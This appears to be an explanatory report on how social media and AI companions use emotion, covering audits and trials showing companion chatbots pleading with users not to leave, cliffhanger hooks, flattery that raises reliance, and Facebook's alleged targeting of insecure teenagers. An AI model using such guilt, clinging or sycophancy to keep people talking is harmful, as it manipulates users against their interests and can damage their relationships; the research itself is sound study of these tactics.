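Something similar happened by accident when Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to compare students who had access with those who did not yet. As Allcott and colleagues report, access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. This suggests that the effect on a whole community can be larger than the effect on one person who quits,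 though not enormously so in this case. But the students were all of similar age, and Facebook was then a site for looking up one another's profiles. It had no news feed, so a ranking algorithm did not cause the decline in their mental health.

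## Do chatbots and AI companions use emotion to keep people talking?

Some AI companions, which are chatbots offered as friends, partners or confidants, use emotion to keep people talking. When researchers said goodbye to five popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies pressed them to stay. In experiments, replies like these made people talk for longer, though the most effective kind worked largely by making people curious, and the kind that sounded neediest had much less effect. In trials lasting several weeks, people grew more attached to warmer chatbots, but the warmth didn't make the average user measurably happier or unhappier.

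### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot when they are about to leave, whereas a social media company can only guess. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues found that 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, the share rose above half after long conversations. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a goodbye gives the app advance notice, which a company that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage".

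The team then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After the app's chatbot replied four times, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "It's time for me to head out", and recorded the answer. They started each conversation afresh so that the chatbot couldn't draw on earlier ones, collected 200 answers from each app, and sorted the answers by hand.

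They judged 37.4% of the answers from the first five apps to be emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish gave no such answers. An early version of the study's abstract gave an overall figure of 43%, which may have left out Chai, since the average for the other four apps is 43.4%.

About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, such as a selfie, or described the chatbot holding the user back by force. A few ignored the user's goodbye.

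The two people who sorted the chatbots' answers agreed almost perfectly, so the categories are clear, but whether all of them count as manipulation is a philosophical question. The audit also didn't compare the chatbots with people. Plenty of hosts say "You're leaving already?" at the door, and De Freitas himself remarks that people may say goodbye ten times before they go. Without knowing how often friends answer like this, it is hard to tell how abnormal the chatbots' rate of 37% is, although grabbing someone by the arm to stop them leaving would be unusual between friends.

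### Which answers kept people in the conversation

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which they had built on GPT-4. A notice then told each participant to choose and send one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied with one of six messages, assigned at random and mostly copied from the apps. After that, participants could click a prominent button to leave, or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

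| Chatbot's answer | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Words written | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 | 70 |

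The last column comes from a later experiment with different people. In the other columns, all five tactics raised every measure of use. The "one more thing" hook raised the number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which is the basis for reports that the tactics increase engagement up to 14-fold. It kept people for another 82 seconds. The message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" had the smallest effect of the five, adding 26 seconds and less than one message.

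The hook's advantage also depends on whether one counts messages or words. People who received it sent more than twice as many messages as people whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed", but wrote only slightly more words in total. Messages from those who received the hook averaged about five words, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?"

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's last answer had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra use after each tactic. Curiosity helped to explain the hook's effect. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not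 help to explain the extra use.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written at least once more after a manipulative answer. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Participants were polite in 42.8%, and one offered to talk again later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Hardly anyone became curious after reading "I exist solely for you". About a fifth of those who answered it objected, and one told Jessie that it was about to stop existing.

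The study's evidence for emotional influence is weaker than the phrase "emotional manipulation" suggests. Its strongest tactic was a cliffhanger, which withholds information and so counts as emotional influence only if "emotion" is defined broadly. The neediest tactic did keep people slightly longer, but apparently because it irritated them or because they were too polite to leave without saying anything, and there is no sign that they felt sorry for Jessie.

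The evidence that curiosity explains the effect also has gaps. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but that increase accounted for only an estimated six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of an extra message. The same hook had added 82 seconds and more than three messages in the first experiment. The three questions people answered afterwards may be a poor measure of curiosity. But in the hook, Jessie also announced having something to say, whereas the ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, so many people may have replied because it was their turn. Comparing the hook with a dull but open-ended answer, such as an offer to save the chat, would show how much of the effect depended on curiosity.

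The hook increased use without raising people's expected enjoyment, but it did not obviously make them stay against their inclinations. They rated their expected enjoyment at about 57 out of 100 whether or not they received the hook.

The second experiment also compared five-minute and 15-minute chats. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require much of a relationship with the chatbot.

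A newer abstract in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people talking when they suspect manipulation. The HBS AI Institute, in a notice for another talk by De Freitas (2026), calls this suspicion "an important cognitive defense". If so, warning people about the tactic could make it less effective.

### Why the most effective hook may survive

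De Freitas and colleagues next asked whether such answers would drive customers away. They showed 1,137 American adults a goodbye to an imaginary companion app, followed by one of the five manipulative answers or a neutral one. Participants then said how likely they were to stop using the app or criticise it to others, and whether the company should be liable or deserved a lawsuit.

The arm-grab and "I exist solely for you" made all four reactions significantly worse. The wish to leave the app, for example, rose from 46 points out of 100 to 74 with the arm-grab and 70 with "I exist solely for you". The "one more thing" hook had no significant effect on any of the four reactions.

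This matters for the argument that companies will drop harmful designs because unhappy users leave. A company that tracked cancellations and complaints would have a reason to remove the clingy answers, but not the answer that had kept people longest. However, participants had only read about an app they didn't use, and one exchange may not show how they would feel after hearing "one more thing" every night for a month.

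In the Tech Policy Press podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when an app uses this hook. That goes a little beyond the results, because participants in this last experiment rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral answer. They seem to have noticed the manipulation when asked about it, but not to have held it against the company.

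### What a paid chat with a stranger can't show

In the first two experiments, the researchers told participants when to say goodbye and what to say, so nobody had actually decided to leave. Some of those who stayed may have thought that continuing to talk was part of the task.

Participants had also known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. "I exist solely for you" is bizarre coming from a new acquaintance, but it might be very hard to ignore from a companion someone has confided in for a year. An earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. The failure to find guilt is therefore weak evidence about such users, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to need a closer bond. Past experience can also affect how people react to a short chat. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's answer reminded them of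 an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide during their relationship.

People responded to machines' needs before chatbots existed. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy released in 1996, had a creature on its screen that died if its owner didn't feed it, and both adults and children grew attached to theirs. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in Karpas's podcast, calls such responses "evolutionary buttons". Owners knew the creature was not alive, and people who use AI companions may be similarly aware. Michal Luria, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in the podcast that very few users don't realise they are talking to a machine.

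Some people who do use companions describe feelings that Jessie could not have produced. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which classifies harms in these relationships, quotes a user telling a companion that it no longer seemed "as invested in our relationship". Another user was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". These accounts show that attachment and dependence occur, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused the isolation.

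Long relationships could also make the tactics less effective. A regular user may learn that the "one more thing" is never very interesting.

### Did the chatbot copy people, or did the company want customers to stay?

A chatbot can plead with a user to stay even if nobody at the company intended it. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many reluctant farewells, so a model playing a devoted girlfriend will probably write some too. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as jealous may act out grabbing the user's arm because the role calls for it. The company may also have instructed the chatbot to prolong conversations, or favoured versions that did so in tests, and any of these causes could produce the same message.

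The audit can't distinguish between them. Flourish gave no manipulative answers, which De Freitas and colleagues take as support for their view that a company's aims influence what its chatbot does. Its answers do prove that a companion app can let people go politely. But Flourish is only one app and may differ from the others in many ways, and the commercial aim of keeping users doesn't by itself explain why PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative answers was more than four times Chai's. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises and whether designers know about it.

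Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that works against its users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites one definition that covers any interface that steers choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. On this definition, a plea copied from a romance novel could be a dark pattern if it benefits the company and leaves the user worse off. A plea may not meet both conditions. For example, the clingiest answers in the experiment might have lost the company customers.

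Researchers have drawn up several lists of such patterns. *Playing Games with My Heart* describes one for mobile games, which sorts them by whether they exploit players' time, money, social ties or psychology. Luria and colleagues' list for chatbots includes extracting personal data, coercive charging and creating a sense of intimacy to prolong use. A third list classifies harmful behaviour by AI companions in conversations that users posted on Reddit. It helps identify kinds of harm but can't show how common they are, because people post the conversations that shocked them.

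Researchers could get better evidence about intention by giving the same goodbye to the underlying model with and without the company's instructions. If only the instructed version pleaded with the user to stay, the instructions would be responsible. Researchers could also check whether a chatbot becomes clingier when someone tries to leave or is equally clingy throughout. Internal test records would show whether the company had noticed that clingy replies lengthened conversations. If it noticed this and kept the replies for that reason, it made a design decision, even if the model first learned to produce them from novels.

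### Flattery and the wish to come back

Pleading at the end of a conversation is a fairly crude way to keep someone talking. A chatbot can also make people want to return by telling them they are right. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update raised the question of whether users would have preferred to keep the flattery.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people considered a hypothetical conflict and either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI response to it. In the first of four scenarios, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning to the AI from about 4.2 to 5.0 points. They also trusted the AI more and rated its response more highly.

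Sycophancy also made people about two points surer that they had been right, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell from about 5.1 to 3.8 points. A pleasant conversation with a chatbot may therefore harm the other person in the quarrel, who had no part in that conversation, a point Ifländer and colleagues also make. Someone who gets on worse with a friend may then need the chatbot more, but the experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to find out.

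The paper's title mentions dependence, but these results concern trust and a stated wish to return. People may want to return to a service because it is good, as they do with a dentist. Showing dependence would require evidence that users relied on the chatbot in a way that harmed them or displaced other people in their lives.

The experiment separately varied how human-like the AI was, and this made no clear difference to whether people wanted to return. The AI's agreement with them seems to have been the attraction. That fits poorly with the idea that a chatbot needs to imitate a person to keep people using it, although a companion's personality may matter much more over months than in one response.

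Chatbots were also sycophantic in more than 70% of messages in conversations with people who came to harm, according to an analysis cited by Ifländer and colleagues. Judging whether that figure is unusually high would require comparing it with conversations of people who came to no harm.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, which followed 981 people for 28 days. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, so the company helped to study its own product. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an "engaging" voice, which they had instructed to be more emotionally expressive. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal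 matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

Participants spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the more expressive, engaging voice. Because speaking and typing take different amounts of time, it is fairer to compare the two voices. Participants spent about 36 seconds more a day with the engaging one.

Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who spoke with an engaging, expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed, meaning they felt less need for the chatbot and less distress when separated from it. Results were similar for people who spoke with a neutral voice, but heavy users of that voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text.

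But comparing people with equal usage can hide part of a design's effect. If the engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the comparison leaves out that increase in dependence. The result describes only the effect for a given amount of use, while a company tuning its chatbot for engagement would be trying to increase use.

Time spent was the clearest warning sign in the trial. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they began. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so the direction of cause is unclear. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week, for example, may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely. Most people were also far from dependent. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45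 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average daily use was a little over the required five minutes.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who chose their own topics.

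In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for signs of emotion in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. If the harms are concentrated in the same way, a trial of about a thousand volunteers is likely to include few of the people most affected.

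### Warmer and colder versions of the same chatbot

Fang and colleagues compared chatbots that differed in several ways at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one quality, which they called relationship-seeking. A highly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in building a bond with the user.

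The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings outsiders can alter. As the model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in these numbers, *v*, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it:

altered state = usual state + λ × *v*.

At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm and sociable, at λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Adjusting λ gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't undo its effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

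For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but they never found them more helpful. By the twentieth conversation, the gap in engagement had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first.

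Attachment showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with warm chatbots scored six points higher on average. Their sadness also grew faster, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker, for example, can keep wanting cigarettes long after they stop giving much pleasure.

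At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had talked to it once, a month earlier. Because saying goodbye took extra time, it is a useful check on the questionnaires. But it doesn't show that warmth produced the attachment, because the warm and cold groups said goodbye about equally often overall. Some people apparently wanted to say goodbye even to the coldest version, and 15.8% of those who did felt worse afterwards.

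Liking and attachment were both highest at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer. Companies may be nearing the most appealing level without aiming for it. If they train models on people's reactions to single conversations, they measure warmth when its advantage is largest and miss the later decline.

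Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they increasingly missed the chatbot while liking it less. This classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That implies rates of very roughly 25% and 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would also have shown it with a cold one. For people who both used a warm chatbot and discussed emotional subjects, the estimate was one additional person for every 11.

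None of this had much effect on well-being. After a month, the emotional health of people with warm and cold chatbots was the same to within about 0.05 SD. Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. Participants who had talked about their feelings and personal lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who had discussed government policy. The personal conversations probably didn't hurt them, because they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group was better off. That comparison is less reliable, however, because people weren't randomly assigned to the studies.

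The trial shows that people can become attached to a chatbot they find less and less appealing. It can't show whether warmth makes people talk for longer, because the researchers fixed how often participants talked and limited each session to a few minutes. A company could use that attachment to get people to talk for longer, but a different experiment would be needed to test whether they would do so unprompted.

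### Relief from loneliness

Companions also do some good, and some of the evidence comes from the team that studied their farewells. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), much of this came from feeling heard. People can also talk to a chatbot at any hour and return to the same subject as often as they want, which may matter a great deal to someone who is depressed and has already called family for support.

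This is compatible with what Kirk and colleagues found, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without making them less lonely a month later. The relief is still worth having, but it becomes a problem if it replaces something that would have lasted, such as a friendship.

To find out whether companions are unusually hard to give up, researchers need to compare them with other pastimes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that assigned people either to talk to Replika or to a group without AI. De Freitas's review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), appears to describe the same trial, and reports that the 183 participants either talked to a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. So a product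 can form a stronger habit than a companion does without simulating affection. But the researchers chose these participants' pastime, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may respond quite differently.

Such people may be common among real users. The same review cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. We can't attribute their loneliness to the chatbot without knowing how they felt before they used it. But the high share does mean that most trials have recruited the wrong people for judging how companions affect their regular users.

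A better trial would start with people who already have an AI companion. Half could keep it as it is, and the rest could use a version with the same personality and memories that lets them leave the first time they say goodbye. After six months, researchers could compare how long the two groups talked to their companions, how lonely they felt and how often they saw their friends. If the second group talked less and felt no lonelier, the pleas to stay had not been helping users.

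## Do companies target emotional states on purpose, and more than before?

Companies deliberately use emotion in advertising, but they openly sell mostly ads matched to the mood of a programme or to a lasting profile of the viewer. The evidence that a platform picked out individuals at low moments comes mainly from Facebook in 2017, and it is incomplete. There is even less evidence about whether the practice is growing, although some critics now say an "attachment economy" is replacing the attention economy.

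### Facebook's research on insecure teenagers

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a confidential document from Facebook's Sydney office. Two Australian executives wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017). The document described how monitoring people's posts, comments and interactions could help the company tell when they felt "defeated", "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". The Drum (2017) mentioned people as young as 14, while RNZ's *Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?* (2017) gave average ages of 16 to 26. The document also referred to moments when young people "need a confidence boost", which companies selling make-up or gym memberships more or less claim to provide.

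Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the newspaper's premise misleading and said the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". Facebook said that an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous and aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

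Most of this is compatible with the leak. Facebook accepted that it had studied how young people expressed their feelings and had shared the results with an advertiser. It denied only that anyone had acted on them, which is the step that would have made this emotional targeting.

Even aggregated data could help advertisers target emotional states. If the research had shown that teenagers tend to feel worst about themselves on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could run ads then and reach many insecure teenagers without knowing how any one of them felt.

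### What Facebook's staff said

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and later wrote a critical book about it. In April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had done what it denied. According to the hearing transcript in Tech Policy Press, *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*, she said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like failures, and that it told advertisers this was a good time to advertise to them. She also said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated it as a good time to sell her a beauty product.

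When a senator then asked her how this worked, Wynn-Williams (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that the company analysed people's photographs, private conversations and posts they had written or deleted, and added financial and health data from brokers. She called the practice "widespread throughout my years at Meta" (Facebook's parent company adopted that name later).

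The two supporting documents she cited are weaker than the testimony. One is 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions", which any advertising agency might have produced. The other is a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from people's activity. But emotional stability is a lasting trait, and knowing that a girl is generally anxious is different from knowing that she has just deleted a photograph of herself. Wynn-Williams also worked in policy rather than on the advertising system. She met senior executives often, so she may well have known how the system worked, but a sales document or an advertiser's order confirming her account would make it much stronger.

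Messages between Facebook employees are better evidence, because they weren't written for the public. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) quoted some in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. As staff discussed how to respond to The Australian, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president for public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not "target on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee mentioned a research topic about young mothers' emotional state and called the matter "a slippery slope" because there was "some level" of behavioural targeting.

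Sherman may have known that Facebook was targeting insecure people, or he may have been unable to rule it out because the advertising software learned from behaviour and nobody had checked what it had learned. If people who have just deleted a selfie are more likely to buy concealer, software that looks for likely buyers may pick them out without any label for insecurity, just as a ranked feed can favour angry posts without labelling them as angry. The remark about behavioural targeting fits the second explanation slightly better, but a few lines from a longer conversation aren't enough to decide between them. In either case, Facebook's public denial was more confident than its deputy chief privacy officer had been when he wrote that message. Meta has responded to Wynn-Williams's allegations by citing its 2017 denial.

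### Research on the teenage brain

Other internal papers concern holding teenagers' attention in general. In a complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) describes "Teen Fundamentals", a May 2020 presentation by researchers looking for ways to help Instagram grow. It drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's own studies. The researchers described teenagers as driven by "emotion, the intrigue of novelty and reward", and said that "the teenage brain happens to be pretty easy to stimulate". According to them, every unexpected find on the app delivers "a dopamine hit". Because approval matters so much to teenagers, likes, comments and messages encourage them to keep coming back.

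This is evidence that Meta studied adolescents' emotional susceptibility with growth in mind, but not that it tracked when a particular teenager was low. A notification that exploits every teenager's wish for approval goes to teenagers whatever their mood. The Facebook research from 2017 would have allowed more selective targeting, based on how a teenager felt at the time.

Internal messages also suggest that the presentation was partly a warning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an employee who called Instagram "a drug" and complained that Adam Mosseri, who runs it, did not want to hear this: "he freaked out when I talked about dopamine in my teen fundamentals leads review". Another employee wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology to promote product engagement".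 These employees may have been describing a strategy they were told to follow or protesting a result they had noticed. Their tone makes the second seem more likely. The facts remain in dispute, and in 2018 Meta denied to the BBC that it had ever set out to make its products addictive.

The Massachusetts complaint quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, telling a conference in 2017 that Facebook's creators set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said they did this by giving people "a little dopamine hit every once in a while", and knew they were exploiting a psychological vulnerability. If Parker's memory is right, the company deliberately used people's wish for approval from its early years, so the 2020 presentation doesn't mark a new direction.

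### Why a patent doesn't show use

In February 2014 Facebook applied for a patent on detecting emotion through a phone or laptop camera. According to the market-research firm CB Insights, the system would capture images of users' faces, even when they were not actively using the camera, to track their reactions to different kinds of content. Another Facebook patent mentions predicting emotion from typing speed, how hard someone presses the keys and how the phone moves. Software could then change the font or spacing of a message to convey the sender's feeling.

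The US patent office granted the camera patent, *Techniques for emotion detection and content delivery* (Naveh, 2017), on 13 June 2017, six weeks after the leak. The application was more than three years old by then, and the patent office chose the grant date, so the timing is not incriminating.

The patents show that Facebook's engineers had thought about reading emotions by 2014, and that the company considered the idea worth the legal fees. They don't show that Facebook built the technology, since companies often patent ideas to stop rivals from using them, or in case they turn out to be useful. Facebook has said that it often patents technology it never implements, and that it definitely doesn't use people's cameras to detect their emotions. To show that it has done so, one would need code, internal records or tests of what the app does with the camera.

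Other companies besides Facebook have shown interest in users' emotions. PBS's *Your Emotions Are For Sale*, an episode of a popular-science series, mentions hundreds of patents for sensing emotion, including one from Snapchat for judging a crowd's mood from its selfies. It also describes Apple's research on inferring mood from heart rate, body temperature and choice of music. But it adds that companies are not using all of this technology, "at least not publicly".

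### Advertising that uses mood

Several media companies openly sell advertising by mood. PBS reported that the *New York Times*, ESPN and *USA Today* had introduced products that predict the emotion a piece of content will evoke. A company advertising in the *New York Times* could choose articles likely to make readers feel self-confident or adventurous. Reuters' *Disney harnesses AI to drive streaming ad technology* (2024) describes a similar tool for television, Disney's "Magic Words", which uses AI to tag scenes in Disney's films and series by content and mood so that brands can match their commercials to the scene. Disney later announced that it would extend the tool to live sport and entertainment.

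These products estimate the mood of an article or scene, on the assumption that the audience shares it. A life-insurance company that buys the slot after a film's funeral scene expects viewers to be thinking about their own deaths, so this is emotional targeting in a broad sense. But the advertiser treats all viewers of the scene alike, whether or not they feel that way. PBS gives an example that comes closer to reading an individual's feelings. ESPN could show travel advertisements to fans whose team is winning but not to fans whose team is losing. It could do this using only the score and the name of each fan's team, without a camera.

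The television maker LG has a deal with a start-up called Zenapse, whose "large emotion model" is supposed to explain what motivates each viewer. ETCentric's *LG and Zenapse Partner on Emotionally Intelligent Advertising* reports that the companies expect to apply the technology across 200 million televisions, and that LG will use it to divide viewers into very specific market segments. LG calls this both "emotionally aware advertising" and "psychographic targeting", according to StreamTV Insider's *LG brings ‘emotionally aware’ targeted advertising to CTV via Zenapse*. Psychographic targeting means sorting people by their values, interests and personality, which marketers did long before smart televisions existed. A segment of people who care about security might respond to frightening advertisements, but belonging to it doesn't mean that someone is frightened at a given moment.

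### Advertising that uses conversations with chatbots

Chatbots give advertisers more direct information about people's emotions, since people often tell chatbots how they feel. On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Users can't opt out, as Nusca noted in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025) when Meta announced the plan. Meta has promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, according to afaqs!'s *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users to personalise ads* (2025).

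Feelings aren't on that list. Someone who tells the assistant about depression is probably talking about health, so Meta's rule should exclude the conversation. It is less clear whether the rule covers someone who writes that they look awful in their holiday photographs or have nobody to spend Christmas with. EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), a letter from 36 organisations to the US consumer regulator, called Meta's chatbot advertising an unprecedented use of deeply sensitive data and asked the regulator to suspend it.

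OpenAI has tested ads in ChatGPT. The company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that the current discussion, the user's past chats and the chatbot's memory of them can all affect which ad appears. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to users it believed to be under 18.

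None of this shows that either company selects advertisements by mood. Showing an advertisement for tomatoes to someone who asks for a pasta recipe doesn't exploit their emotions. But keeping conversations from advertisers doesn't prevent such exploitation, because the platform's software can do the targeting. If it detects that people who have just described a break-up click on advertisements for dating apps, it can show them those advertisements automatically, and the dating company will see only that its campaign is going well.

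### How well would software need to read emotion?

Software that recognises emotions rests on disputed psychology. Ifländer and colleagues point out that most of the data used to train and test it sorts feelings into a few basic categories, following the psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. This approach assumes that people everywhere express emotions in much the same way, which many psychologists reject. It also groups different feelings together. Frustration is labelled as anger, for example, although a frustrated customer may want help and an angry one may want an apology. The categories also leave out what an emotion is about. A teenager who is angry with her brother may type as fast as one who is angry with her own body, but only the second is a likely customer for diet pills.

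Software may also misread some social groups more than others, since it can attribute particular emotions to some groups more readily. Ifländer and colleagues worry that people whose emotions are repeatedly misread will start to censor what they express.

Good test results don't always show that software can detect moods, because designers sometimes define moods by the same behaviour the software tracks, as in the simulated recommendation system described earlier. A real test would compare the software's predictions with how people say they feel at the time, though those reports are imperfect too.

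But an advertiser can profit from software that is usually wrong when it flags someone as insecure. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 teenagers feel insecure at a given moment, and a detector flags 70% of them and 20% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not insecure | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| **Total** | **225** | **775** | **1,000** |

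Only 35 of the 225 flagged teenagers, or 16%, feel insecure. As a way of understanding teenagers the detector is useless. Now suppose that insecure teenagers buy an advertised product 2% of the time and others 1% of the time. Showing the advertisement to 225 teenagers chosen at random would lead to 2.36 sales on average, and showing it to the flagged ones would lead to

35 × 0.02 + 190 × 0.01 = 2.6 sales,

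which is 10% more. That could be worth paying for. Meanwhile the advertisement reaches 70% of the insecure teenagers instead of the 22.5% that a random selection would reach. So a poor detector can still concentrate advertising on vulnerable people, even though most of those who see it are fine.

The weakness of emotion recognition is therefore a good reason to doubt the claims of companies that sell it, but it doesn't show that vulnerable people are safe. A company can test whether advertisements sell better after someone deletes a selfie without detecting any emotion. Emotions are also easier to detect when people describe them in words. Software may not be able to tell grief from tiredness in a photograph of a face, but it can easily recognise grief in "my dad died on Tuesday". Simulated experiments have shown that a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn from what people write which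 of them are easy to manipulate.

### The claim that an attachment economy has arrived

The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, has criticised the attention economy for years. In January 2026 it announced that economy's successor, the attachment economy. Its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) argues that social media turned people's focus into a commodity, and that AI chatbots are now doing the same to their "capacity for human connection and bonding". The group's podcast episode *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026) describes this economy as "entirely new".

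The argument comes from the researcher Zak Stein, and Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready* sets it out at length. Stein starts from the premise that attachment is a brain system that evolved to keep young mammals near the adults who look after them. In his view, a child's first attachments become a template for later ones, and their quality is the main predictor of mental health. Few psychologists would deny that early attachments matter, but the article offers no evidence for the stronger claim that they are the main predictor. The premise also supports more concern about children than about adults, whose templates have already formed.

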